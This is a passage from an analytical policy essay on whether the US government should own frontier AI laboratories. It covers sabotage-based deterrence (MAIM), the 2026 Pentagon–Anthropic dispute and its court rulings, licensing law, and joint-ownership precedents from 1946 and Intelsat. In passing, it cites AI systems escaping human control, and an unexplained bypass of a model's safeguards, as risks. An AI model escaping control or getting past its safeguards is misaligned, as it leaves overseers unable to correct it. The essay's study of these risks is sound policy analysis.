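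Others doubt that there will be a decisive advantage to win. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, call the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" dangerous and misguided. They expect AGI to be useful in many fields and to benefit most the country that applies it best. A secret military project could therefore start an arms race for an advantage that doesn't exist. The United States might also lose that race, since China is adding electricity generation five times as fast and is good at vast construction projects. They recommend a public, civilian programme modelled on Apollo. The US government ran Apollo too, so their objection is to secrecy and a military purpose, both of which a state-owned project could in principle avoid.

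### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, also expect states to attack one another's projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that the threat of such attacks could create stability. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each state threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, so no state finds a bid worthwhile.

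The threats would escalate in steps. Each government would begin by spying on the other's laboratories, as both would do anyway. If it found a dangerous project, it would move on to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. Open cyberattacks would come next, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. At each step the other side would have a chance to back down.

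The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can still retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains that under MAIM a state would instead disrupt a rival's AI project before it became dangerous. The threat could work even if nobody could prove who had carried out the sabotage, because developers would still expect to lose their work.

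This is also why TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* opposes a Manhattan Project for AI. It argues that rivals would not stand by if an American monopoly on power were imminent. Fortifying the project would not solve the problem, since China could see the fortifications as a further escalation. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends keeping projects vulnerable to attack, and even building data centres in remote areas so that a strike would kill few civilians. A government that owned its developers could follow this advice, but it is hard to imagine Congress spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a strategic asset and then agreeing to leave it exposed to Chinese sabotage.

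Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage would eventually lead to negotiated limits. A government that fears a false alarm could prompt sabotage has a reason to let its rival check what it is doing. Checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres could gradually supplement spying. The two countries could then agree on what neither would build, and each would know that the other could detect a breach and stop it. The threat of sabotage would enforce their agreement, roughly as the court did for the builder and his customer.

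*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that using threats to obtain inspections is circular. A state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it needs a believable threat to get the inspections. It could instead threaten things it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets outside AI, but other states would have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

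Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can begin with what their spies and hackers can already do. That was plausible in 2025, when they described security at most laboratories as remarkably lax. It would be much less plausible if state security services guarded every laboratory, as they would in Aschenbrenner's project.

### Red lines and false alarms

In nuclear deterrence, both sides can recognise the event that would bring retaliation. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because of this clear red line. MAIM's main candidate for a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human involvement.

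MIRI thinks this line comes too late and is too unclear. AI systems already help with AI research, and developers can hand over a little more of that work each month without any one step seeming to justify an attack. A model trained to write better software also gets better at AI research, whether or not anyone intended it. If the last stage took only days or weeks, a rival might not notice in time.

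Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a vague threat can work. But both governments would know about a cyberattack that blacked out a city, while an American laboratory could let AI systems take over its research with no visible change outside the building.

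Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments would struggle to see even the signs of a rival's progress that they knew to look for. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm can matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because it needed less computing power than they expected. Progress may also come in bursts across many laboratories, too quickly for intelligence agencies to follow. A spy who gets close enough to judge a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too.

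In Arnold's example of a false alarm, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when China is preparing a national cloud computing service. Washington sabotages the data centres and China retaliates. In the opposite error, the analysts miss a new way of designing models and China reaches superintelligence first. If leaders fear the second mistake more, they will act on weaker evidence. Each side also knows that the other is thinking this way, which gives both another reason to strike first.

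A single state-owned project would leave foreign analysts with fewer laboratories to watch, but it could also be harder to infiltrate. Arnold believes that Chinese laboratories are already harder to infiltrate than American ones, partly because of their close ties to the government, and an American project under military security would probably become just as closed.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they think this is true of any race to superintelligence. On their view, MAIM gives frightened governments some agreed steps short of war. This is a fair answer to critics who compare MAIM with a world in which nobody thinks of attacking. It is weaker if Chinese leaders are not yet thinking about attacks, since adopting MAIM would mean telling them that the United States is thinking about them.

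### How a fortified project changes the threat

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argued that a state loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or a rival sabotages it, so a determined government might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. They also warned that both sides would watch each other so nervously that the result might be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

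Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a government that refused to stop. If rivals tied their worst threats to an intelligence recursion, that government would have a reason to choose a slower, safer method. Defending against sabotage would also divert money and staff from research. If the government fortified its project anyway and refused all talks, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

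But a rival must still be able to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it could, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. MIRI is more doubtful, because developers can return to a copy of the model saved before the sabotage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In two series of tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress at a slower pace. MIRI's essayist had not yet seen even physical strikes halt AI development in a game.

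If sabotage only causes delay, a government that wants to deter its rival has to threaten something worse. It would have to punish the rival by attacking targets outside the AI programme, which brings it closer to a general war.

State ownership could push both countries towards preventive coercion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for deterrence over racing, but warns that large, state-backed projects might become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes, a situation it calls dangerously unstable. Security services could block such sabotage, and a merged project might be easier to hit with missiles. The RAND critics thought neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If Washington moved its frontier work to a few guarded sites, that objection would be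 weaker.

This seems to be the best argument that ownership itself raises the risk of preventive attack, but it depends on the government fortifying and concentrating the work. Buying the companies and leaving their laboratories where they are would change the risk much less. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect that some states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of either stealing the leading models or disrupting their development. A fortified American project could therefore provoke an attack from a country that was never competing for the lead in AI.

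### Restraint and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. New drugs would still need trials and new weapons would still need factories, so neither country would gain control over the other in a single month. He thinks the more likely danger is a growing series of separate harms, such as engineered diseases, cyberattacks on infrastructure and AI systems that escape control. Bombing Chinese data centres would do little about most of these.

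Under Mazarr's plan, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would improve its intelligence about AI projects abroad and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, it would prepare to withstand attacks by dispersing and concealing parts of its AI infrastructure, fortifying the rest and keeping spare capacity. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace during the Cold War depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike and respond, which left neither with much to gain from striking first. MAIM would do the reverse by keeping both sides permanently ready to strike.

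In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a related RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose making the American AI industry more resilient, and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI without trying to win the race or slow it down.

Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable, while Mazarr wants to hide, scatter and protect them. Which advice is safer depends largely on how suddenly AI could change the balance of power. If a few months of automated research could settle the contest, Beijing would see a fortified American project as one it had to stop immediately or lose the chance to stop. If progress is gradual, Beijing would mainly conclude from the fortification that a surprise attack would achieve little.

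Mazarr admits that what leaders believe will matter at least as much as what is true. Most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts do not currently expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage and see the contest as gradual. If so, Beijing does not yet hold one of the beliefs behind the Manhattan trap. A fortified American project, launched with speeches about permanent superiority, might change that. His plan would also suit a government that owned several scattered laboratories better than one that merged them. And a promise not to attack would have to hold during the crisis when one side was most tempted to break it.

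### If the leader did the coercing

MAIM assumes that each side can sabotage the other, but a country with a large enough lead might be able to stop its rivals while protecting itself. Marsh's Plan B, in which the United States sabotages projects that refuse to cooperate, relies on roughly this kind of advantage. The best argument for the plan is that coercion might be less dangerous than an open race. Several hurried projects might each build a system nobody could control, whereas a leader that had stopped the others could take its time.

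Suppose an open race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that a leader with no one close behind could reduce the risk from its own project to 10%. If w is the chance that coercion starts a catastrophic war, coercion is safer when

w + (1 − w) × 0.10 < 0.20, or w < 0.11

The leader could accept up to an 11% risk of such a war and still be better off. If the extra time reduced the risk from its own project only to 18%, the limit would fall to about 2%. The argument therefore holds only if the leader would use the extra time for safety work and the risk of war with a nuclear power is fairly small.

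The leader would also have to find every serious project, including hidden ones, and keep them all shut down for years while computing got cheaper. MIRI's doubts about sabotage apply here too, although a leader with far better AI might succeed where today's hackers would not.

The leader would also need to control the systems it used. Katzke and Futerman point out that a decisive advantage probably requires extremely rapid progress, which leaves the least time to learn how to control the resulting systems. By the time a country could stop everyone else, it might already have taken most of the risk it wanted to prevent.

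Coercion would then work only if China gave in. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Chinese leaders would also have to believe that the United States would not go on to demand more than the prevention of dangerous AI. If they expected to lose their independence anyway, they would have less reason to hold back.

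A less ambitious version would act much earlier. MIRI proposes red lines on making advanced chips or concentrating computing power in large data centres. Governments can observe these activities more easily than the automation of research, and would not need superhuman AI to enforce a limit on them. Export controls on chips already work a little like this, though they slow China without restricting the United States. In 2023 MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such an attack could still start a war, but the coalition would at least be enforcing a rule that its own members obeyed.

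MIRI's version would prevent advanced AI from being built anywhere, including in the enforcing country. This makes it easier to present to China as non-proliferation, but harder to justify to a government that has just bought its AI industry to win the race. The US and China might also need less coercion than this argument assumes. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race using game theory and finds that shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation. If both governments took those dangers seriously enough, a leading country that used force would be risking nuclear war for restraint it might have obtained by agreement.

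## The case that control matters and ownership does not

A president who orders an act of sabotage is responsible for it whether the laboratory is private or state-owned, and a law against large training runs can bind both. People who think ownership does not matter conclude that Chinese leaders should look at what Washington can order.

Proponents of this view argue that governments can already direct private developers, and that rival governments already treat those developers as arms of the state. How much Beijing fears American AI depends on how much control it believes Washington has over developers, but the value of an American promise depends on Washington's actual control. The events of 2026 suggest that Beijing overestimates that control.

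### How each government sees the other's companies

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives three reasons why private ownership probably doesn't reassure a rival, even though companies and governments often want different things. First, a government can buy the most dangerous capabilities from companies that stay independent, much as it buys weapons from defence contractors. In 2025 the Pentagon made agreements of this kind with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Second, the companies and the government may grow closer, so a rival that plans ahead can't count on them staying as separate as they are today. Third, foreign leaders may believe the ties are close even if they aren't.

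Patell and Guest cite Xiao (2025) as evidence that foreigners do believe this. Xiao studied how China's military reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers, Xiao found, saw private firms' capabilities as an extension of the state's. They consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power, even though DeepMind was based in London and owned by Google's parent company rather than the US government.

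The reaction of Chinese military researchers to DeepMind is good evidence that private ownership does not prevent suspicion. It is weaker evidence that ownership makes no difference, because nobody knows how they would have reacted if the Pentagon had owned DeepMind. Military researchers also have a professional interest in treating foreign advances as threats, and they don't decide whether China attacks.

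American officials similarly give little weight to who owns a Chinese company. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies includes Tencent and Alibaba, neither of which the state owns. Washington's case against the telecoms company Huawei relied heavily on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations to support intelligence work regardless of who owns them.

The Cairo Review argues that each country now takes the other's soft nationalisation for militarisation. It says Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency (NSA), as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override the government's security claims. They can also point to a former NSA director on OpenAI's board, and to reports that the agency used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese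 networks. American analysts often describe Chinese laboratories as nationalised in all but name.

Even the companies' safety warnings can add to the suspicion. When the head of an American laboratory compares advanced AI to nuclear weapons, he may be asking for regulation, but officials in Beijing who assume he works closely with the US government may think he is describing what that government intends to build. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the comparison, saying that he recommends his chips to his family and would not recommend atomic bombs to anybody.

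If the Cairo Review is right, buying the laboratories would add less to Chinese fears than it first appears, because much of that fear already exists. Keeping the laboratories private wouldn't calm Beijing much either. New safety rules could also alarm Chinese leaders if they saw the rules as the US government taking charge of a weapon.

### What the Pentagon could make Anthropic do

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best test so far of how much control Washington has without ownership. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those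 two.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the first threat implied Anthropic endangered national security, while the second implied national security depended on it.

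Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March Hegseth designated the company a risk under two procurement laws. He did not carry out his threat to invoke the Defense Production Act, so the dispute did not settle whether the Act can force a developer to remove its limits.

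Two courts then reached different results, partly because the two laws differ. One, section 3252 of the US military code, covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism without first giving it a hearing. Hegseth, she found, had no authority to forbid contractors' unrelated dealings with the company.

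The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers manipulation of a product by "any person". On 25 September the DC Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold Hegseth's designation of Anthropic under this law. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that the company manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that a good motive made no difference.

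The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. That ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin blocked Trump's wider ban.

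The legal position could still change. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

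The Pentagon never obtained the unrestricted Claude it had asked for. As a large customer, it could take its own business and its contractors' defence business elsewhere, which is strong pressure, but a developer willing to bear the loss can still refuse. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the appeal, objected that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

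The two courts also differed over how much control a developer keeps. Lin found that once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see how the Pentagon used it, and could not change it or shut it down. The appeals court worried that Anthropic could train limits into a model that might make a defence system fail when a commander needed it. Both can be right, because a government controls the copy of a model it holds but still depends on the developer to train the next one.

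To make a deal with China on restraint, Washington would need the power to make developers delay a model or halt a training run. It did not use that power against Anthropic when the Pentagon pressed the company to permit more uses of its models. A company that expected to lose its whole market by pausing would be very unlikely to pause just to keep a defence contract.

### Fable 5, the June order and the September accord

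Officials came closer to that kind of power with Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. The government ordered a temporary restriction on access to the model because, according to Anthropic, officials believed they had found a way to bypass its safeguards. They gave the company no details. The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon's cloud business had raised the concern. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

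So the government could delay a model that its developer considered ready for release, but it is much less clear whether the government could have forced the delay on a company that resisted. The Cairo Review describes a process improvised by cloud providers, laboratories, intelligence agencies and the White House, and says nobody has settled who has the authority to restrict a model. An American negotiator could not safely promise Beijing to use a power whose legal basis is unknown. A Chinese analyst, however, would see that the model became unavailable after Washington asked.

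Amazon's part in the episode suggests another route to control. Most developers train and run their models in data centres that belong to a few cloud companies. If a law required those companies to refuse certain work, officials could restrict many developers at once without owning any of them.

Trump's June executive order gave Washington no such power. An executive order directs federal agencies and can bind private companies only if the Constitution or a law gives the president authority over them. Biden's reporting rules rested on the Defense Production Act, but Trump's channel for testing models before release is voluntary. The government can run tests and ask for changes, but the order gives it no means to punish a developer that declines testing or releases a model after bad results.

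The tests could still worry Beijing. Officials keep the benchmarks and the developers' information confidential, so Chinese leaders can see that American models are going into a secret government programme but not whether the government is looking for dangers or for weapons.

The White House accord of 29 September has even less legal force. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, who agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The accord might help in talks by giving Washington a list of practices that all six companies have publicly accepted, but the president would have little recourse if one of them dropped out.

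### What a private owner can still refuse

None of these episodes gave the president a settled power to stop a training run, which is the main objection to the view that ownership adds nothing. Chinese leaders might reasonably trust a promise about a government-run laboratory more than one about companies that can resist the government.

Companies can sue, and sometimes win quickly. Anthropic filed its California case on 9 March, and Judge Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days later. If Washington had promised Beijing an immediate halt and a judge suspended the order enforcing it in the same way, the deal might collapse before an appeal. A state laboratory would have no separate owner to bring such a case.

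Courts don't always side with companies in a security dispute. In April the appeals court refused to suspend Hegseth's other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a fairly contained financial loss for one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. But a president can't count on the courts to side with the government. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep them working during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. A president who tried to take over the AI laboratories without Congress would face the same objection.

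A state laboratory may also lobby against a deal, as a company can. In 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, the two government-owned laboratories that designed American nuclear weapons, met President Carter to argue against a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Carter never concluded the treaty, although he had other reasons for hesitating.

A private company can move work abroad by renting computing power in another country, which is harder for a state laboratory to do. That possibility worries Beijing as well as Washington. The Cairo Review lists Chinese laboratories' use of offshore data centres or foreign cloud services as one thing that might push China towards taking over the laboratories.

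A company's right to refuse military work could make some promises stronger. Suppose Washington promised Beijing that it would not build fully autonomous weapons with AI. A developer that refused to supply them would make it harder for Washington to cheat, and state ownership would remove that obstacle. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute complains in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that such a supplier leaves the military uncertain about what it can do. Chinese planners might welcome that uncertainty, but it doesn't offer them much protection, because Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns.

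The gap between the control Washington has and the control Beijing thinks it has creates another danger. Suppose the two countries agree on a ceiling for training runs, and China then catches an American company above it. Chinese analysts had put the chance that Washington would secretly order a breach at 5%. If they also thought there was a 10% chance that a company would cheat without such an order, the probability that Washington was responsible is

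0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.34

If they believed that American companies do almost nothing without official approval, they might put the chance of unauthorised cheating at only 1%. The probability then becomes

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.84

If the US government owned AI companies but did not control them, a crime by one executive would look like a decision by the president. The government would get the blame for everything the companies did without having the power to prevent it.

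### Licences and criminal law

Congress could give the government much more of that power without having it buy any shares. It could prohibit anyone from training a model above a certain size without a licence, let officials suspend the licence, and make executives who ignored the rule liable to prison. It could require cloud companies to check that a customer had a licence before renting out large amounts of computing power. Export controls could cover work that a company tried to move abroad. Under American law, a wilful breach of those controls can already bring up to 20 years in prison.

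Nuclear power shows that a government can control a dangerous technology without owning it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government ownership of the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Congress let private companies own reactors under licence in 1954 and fissile material in 1964, but the government kept control over who could hold the material and what they could do with it. The United States signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

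Governments have also used criminal law to make private industry comply with a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to criminalize the activities the treaty bans, both for people and companies on its territory and for its citizens abroad. A privately owned chemical company can therefore be prosecuted for making nerve gas.

A licensing law would avoid most of the faults Lin found in the government's treatment of Anthropic. It would apply to every developer, whatever its executives had said about the president, and could give each one a hearing. Congress could write it for AI, whereas Hegseth had used a law about sabotage against a company that was open about its restrictions. Companies might still demand compensation or claim a right to publish their models, but they would have a weaker case against a general law than against an improvised order.

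A licensing law would probably give Washington most of the bargaining advantage it could gain from ownership, except in a sudden crisis before Congress had acted. A company could still hide a training run, a president might decline to enforce the law, and a later Congress could repeal it. State ownership carries similar risks, because the managers of a state laboratory could also hide work and a president could restart a halted laboratory with a single order.

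But the United States currently has neither a licensing law nor ownership. China's existing controls are closer to a licensing system, which is one reason Beijing may find it hard to believe that Washington can't order its companies to stop.

### What would show that title matters

The US government's stake in Intel is a small test of whether ownership in itself matters to Chinese military writers, because the stake came without control over the company's chips. If they began to treat Intel as more of a state body after the sale, it probably does. If their views changed only when Intel took on new defence work, control probably matters more. A passive stake in OpenAI would be a better test, especially if researchers could compare the Chinese reaction with the reaction to the June order, which changed officials' access to models but not who owned them.

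Researchers could also extend Xiao's work by comparing Chinese writing about government laboratories such as Los Alamos with writing about private companies that do similar work for the Pentagon. Ownership alone might not explain any difference, since government laboratories also tend to be more secret and more closely tied to weapons.

Since 2023, US restrictions on advanced AI chips have covered companies headquartered in China whether they are private or state-owned. This suggests that American officials care more about a company's location and the reach of the Chinese state than about who owns its shares. The most convincing evidence of whether Beijing cares about ownership would come from the talks themselves. If Chinese negotiators offered more for a promise about a state-owned American laboratory than for the same promise about private laboratories under a strict licensing law, that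 would suggest ownership matters to them.

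## The case for joint or multinational ownership

Whether Washington licensed private laboratories or ran one of its own, Chinese officials would still have to infer what happened inside from outside evidence such as satellite photographs or electricity bills. If China owned part of a laboratory, Chinese engineers could work there and would know which models it was training, how capable those models were and what people used them for. Supporters of joint ownership think it could replace much of verification, the means by which each side checks that the other is keeping an agreement.

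Joint ownership could not replace all verification. An engineer in a joint laboratory learns nothing about a secret laboratory elsewhere, so the partners would also have to ban rival projects and look for violations. But detecting a banned project may be much easier than working out what a permitted one is for. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report first made this argument in full in 1946, about atomic bombs.

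### Why the consultants of 1946 distrusted inspection

That January the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, how the world might control atomic energy. The committee gave the problem to five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company; Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb; and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies.

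*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, rejects the obvious plan, in which every country would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check. The consultants had started with that plan and decided unanimously against it after seven weeks.

The consultants' main difficulty was that making reactor fuel and making bombs involve many of the same steps. An inspector at a uranium mine cannot tell what the owner intends to do with the uranium. The consultants cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. They doubted that good scientists would take such dreary work, and thought that an agency without them would soon fall behind and be unable to look for factories that used principles it didn't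 know about. Constant searches by foreigners would also cause resentment. A government that suspected its neighbours of cheating would have a reason to start its own secret programme, even if it had meant to comply.

The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines, own every plant that could make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still run small research reactors, make medical isotopes and eventually generate power with "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would have treated to make it hard to use in a bomb.

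Ownership would make inspection simpler because inspectors would no longer have to judge anyone's intentions. A uranium mine that did not belong to the Authority would be illegal whatever its operator planned to do with the ore. The Authority would also employ many of the people who knew most about the technology. An engineer who visited a national reactor to advise on its design would probably notice more than an auditor.

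Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps of the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each sensitive good on the nuclear export lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. So a joint AI project could probably track most new chips. But uranium had few other uses in 1946, while the chips that train frontier models also run chatbots, search engines and drug research. If the partners let companies keep large data centres for those purposes, inspectors would again have to judge what a permitted facility was doing.

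The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, but it moved further than they hoped. They thought denatured plutonium would take a major technical effort to use in a bomb, but in 1962 American weapons scientists exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium. A joint AI project would have to redraw its line far more often, because each improvement in algorithms lets people do more with the same chips.

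### What Baruch changed, and who had to go first

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present an American plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He kept the Authority but asked for "dominion" over uranium mines instead of outright ownership. He also added swift penalties for any country that broke the agreement, which no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape. The consultants had relied more on warning, since an illegal mine or a seized plant would alert other countries in time to respond.

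Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite. Countries would first sign a convention banning atomic bombs and destroy any they had within three months. International controls would come later, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, so it would have to disarm before it knew whether the controls worked. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have to admit foreign survey teams while the United States kept its bombs.

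Soviet diplomats objected to losing the veto, to foreigners inspecting their industry, and eventually to international ownership itself. Most members of the United Nations sided with Washington at the time, so Moscow would have seen an Authority that answered to the majority as American management of Soviet mines and factories.

The consultants had seen that the order of steps might decide whether governments accepted the plan, but they thought it would not affect whether the plan worked and left it to diplomats. They also reassured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would still have its plants and be in "a favorable position" to make bombs. Acheson's committee added that the United States need not stop making bombs when the new agency began work. These passages were meant to make the plan safer for Americans, but Soviet readers could also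 see from them what they stood to lose by going first.

Suppose a completed deal was worth 10 to each side and no deal was worth 0, while a side that went first and was then cheated would end up with −10. If p is the chance that the other side completes its part, going first makes sense when

10p − 10(1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/2

If each government put that chance at 40%, both would welcome a deal in which the other went first, but neither would go first. Smaller steps help because each side risks less at a time, and the consultants wanted to release information and transfer plants in stages. But some steps are hard to reverse. Once a survey had shown American officers where Soviet factories were, or Washington had shared information about reactors, neither government could take that knowledge back.

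The talks might have failed regardless of which side had to act first. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In July 1946 the United States exploded two bombs in the Pacific while the delegates were meeting, and Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. The talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan* describes the American half of the bargain as a "pinky promise" to disarm eventually. Moscow saw it roughly that way, though Gromyko was asking for just as much trust.

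*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about governing dangerous technologies. It finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". A president might endorse joint ownership of AI because he expected Beijing to refuse and wanted it to take the blame. Public endorsements are therefore weak evidence that either government would sign. An offer to make a serious sacrifice before the other side did would be better evidence.

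Zaidi and Dafoe also expect secrecy to be important, as it was in 1946, when UN delegates could not judge the American plan without learning some American secrets. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. A year would matter much more in AI, where few people think the United States is more than a year or so ahead.

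In talks about a joint AI project, the United States would probably want China to register its chips and stop its largest training runs before Chinese engineers saw the best American models. China would probably want to see the models first. Neither demand is unreasonable, but together they would produce the same kind of deadlock as the 1946 US–Soviet talks on international control of atomic energy.

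### A precedent in which one country had most of the votes

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a less ambitious model. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone but chose partners, largely because it wanted to win over developing countries before the Soviet Union did. The United States founded Intelsat in 1964 with several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members contributed capital and received satellite service, technical information and a return on their investment.

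Votes depended on how much each country used the system. The United States began with 60.1%, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed support from partners holding 12.5% of the votes, so some Europeans had to agree. For matters such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

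The United States also gave up power later, as it had expected to. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped its share at 40% and began to take management away from the American company that had run the satellite system. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a dominant country to share control of AI, but satellites for telephone calls and television did not give the United States the means to ignore other countries. A country that had run the world's most capable AI for several years might well have those means by the time it had to renegotiate.

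Intelsat is much less useful as a guide to bargaining with a rival. The Soviet Union stayed out and in 1971 started its own network, which remained small. Armed forces also used separate satellites, so Intelsat did not have to decide whether a member could use the shared system to prepare for war.

### Who would own, run and guard a joint AI project

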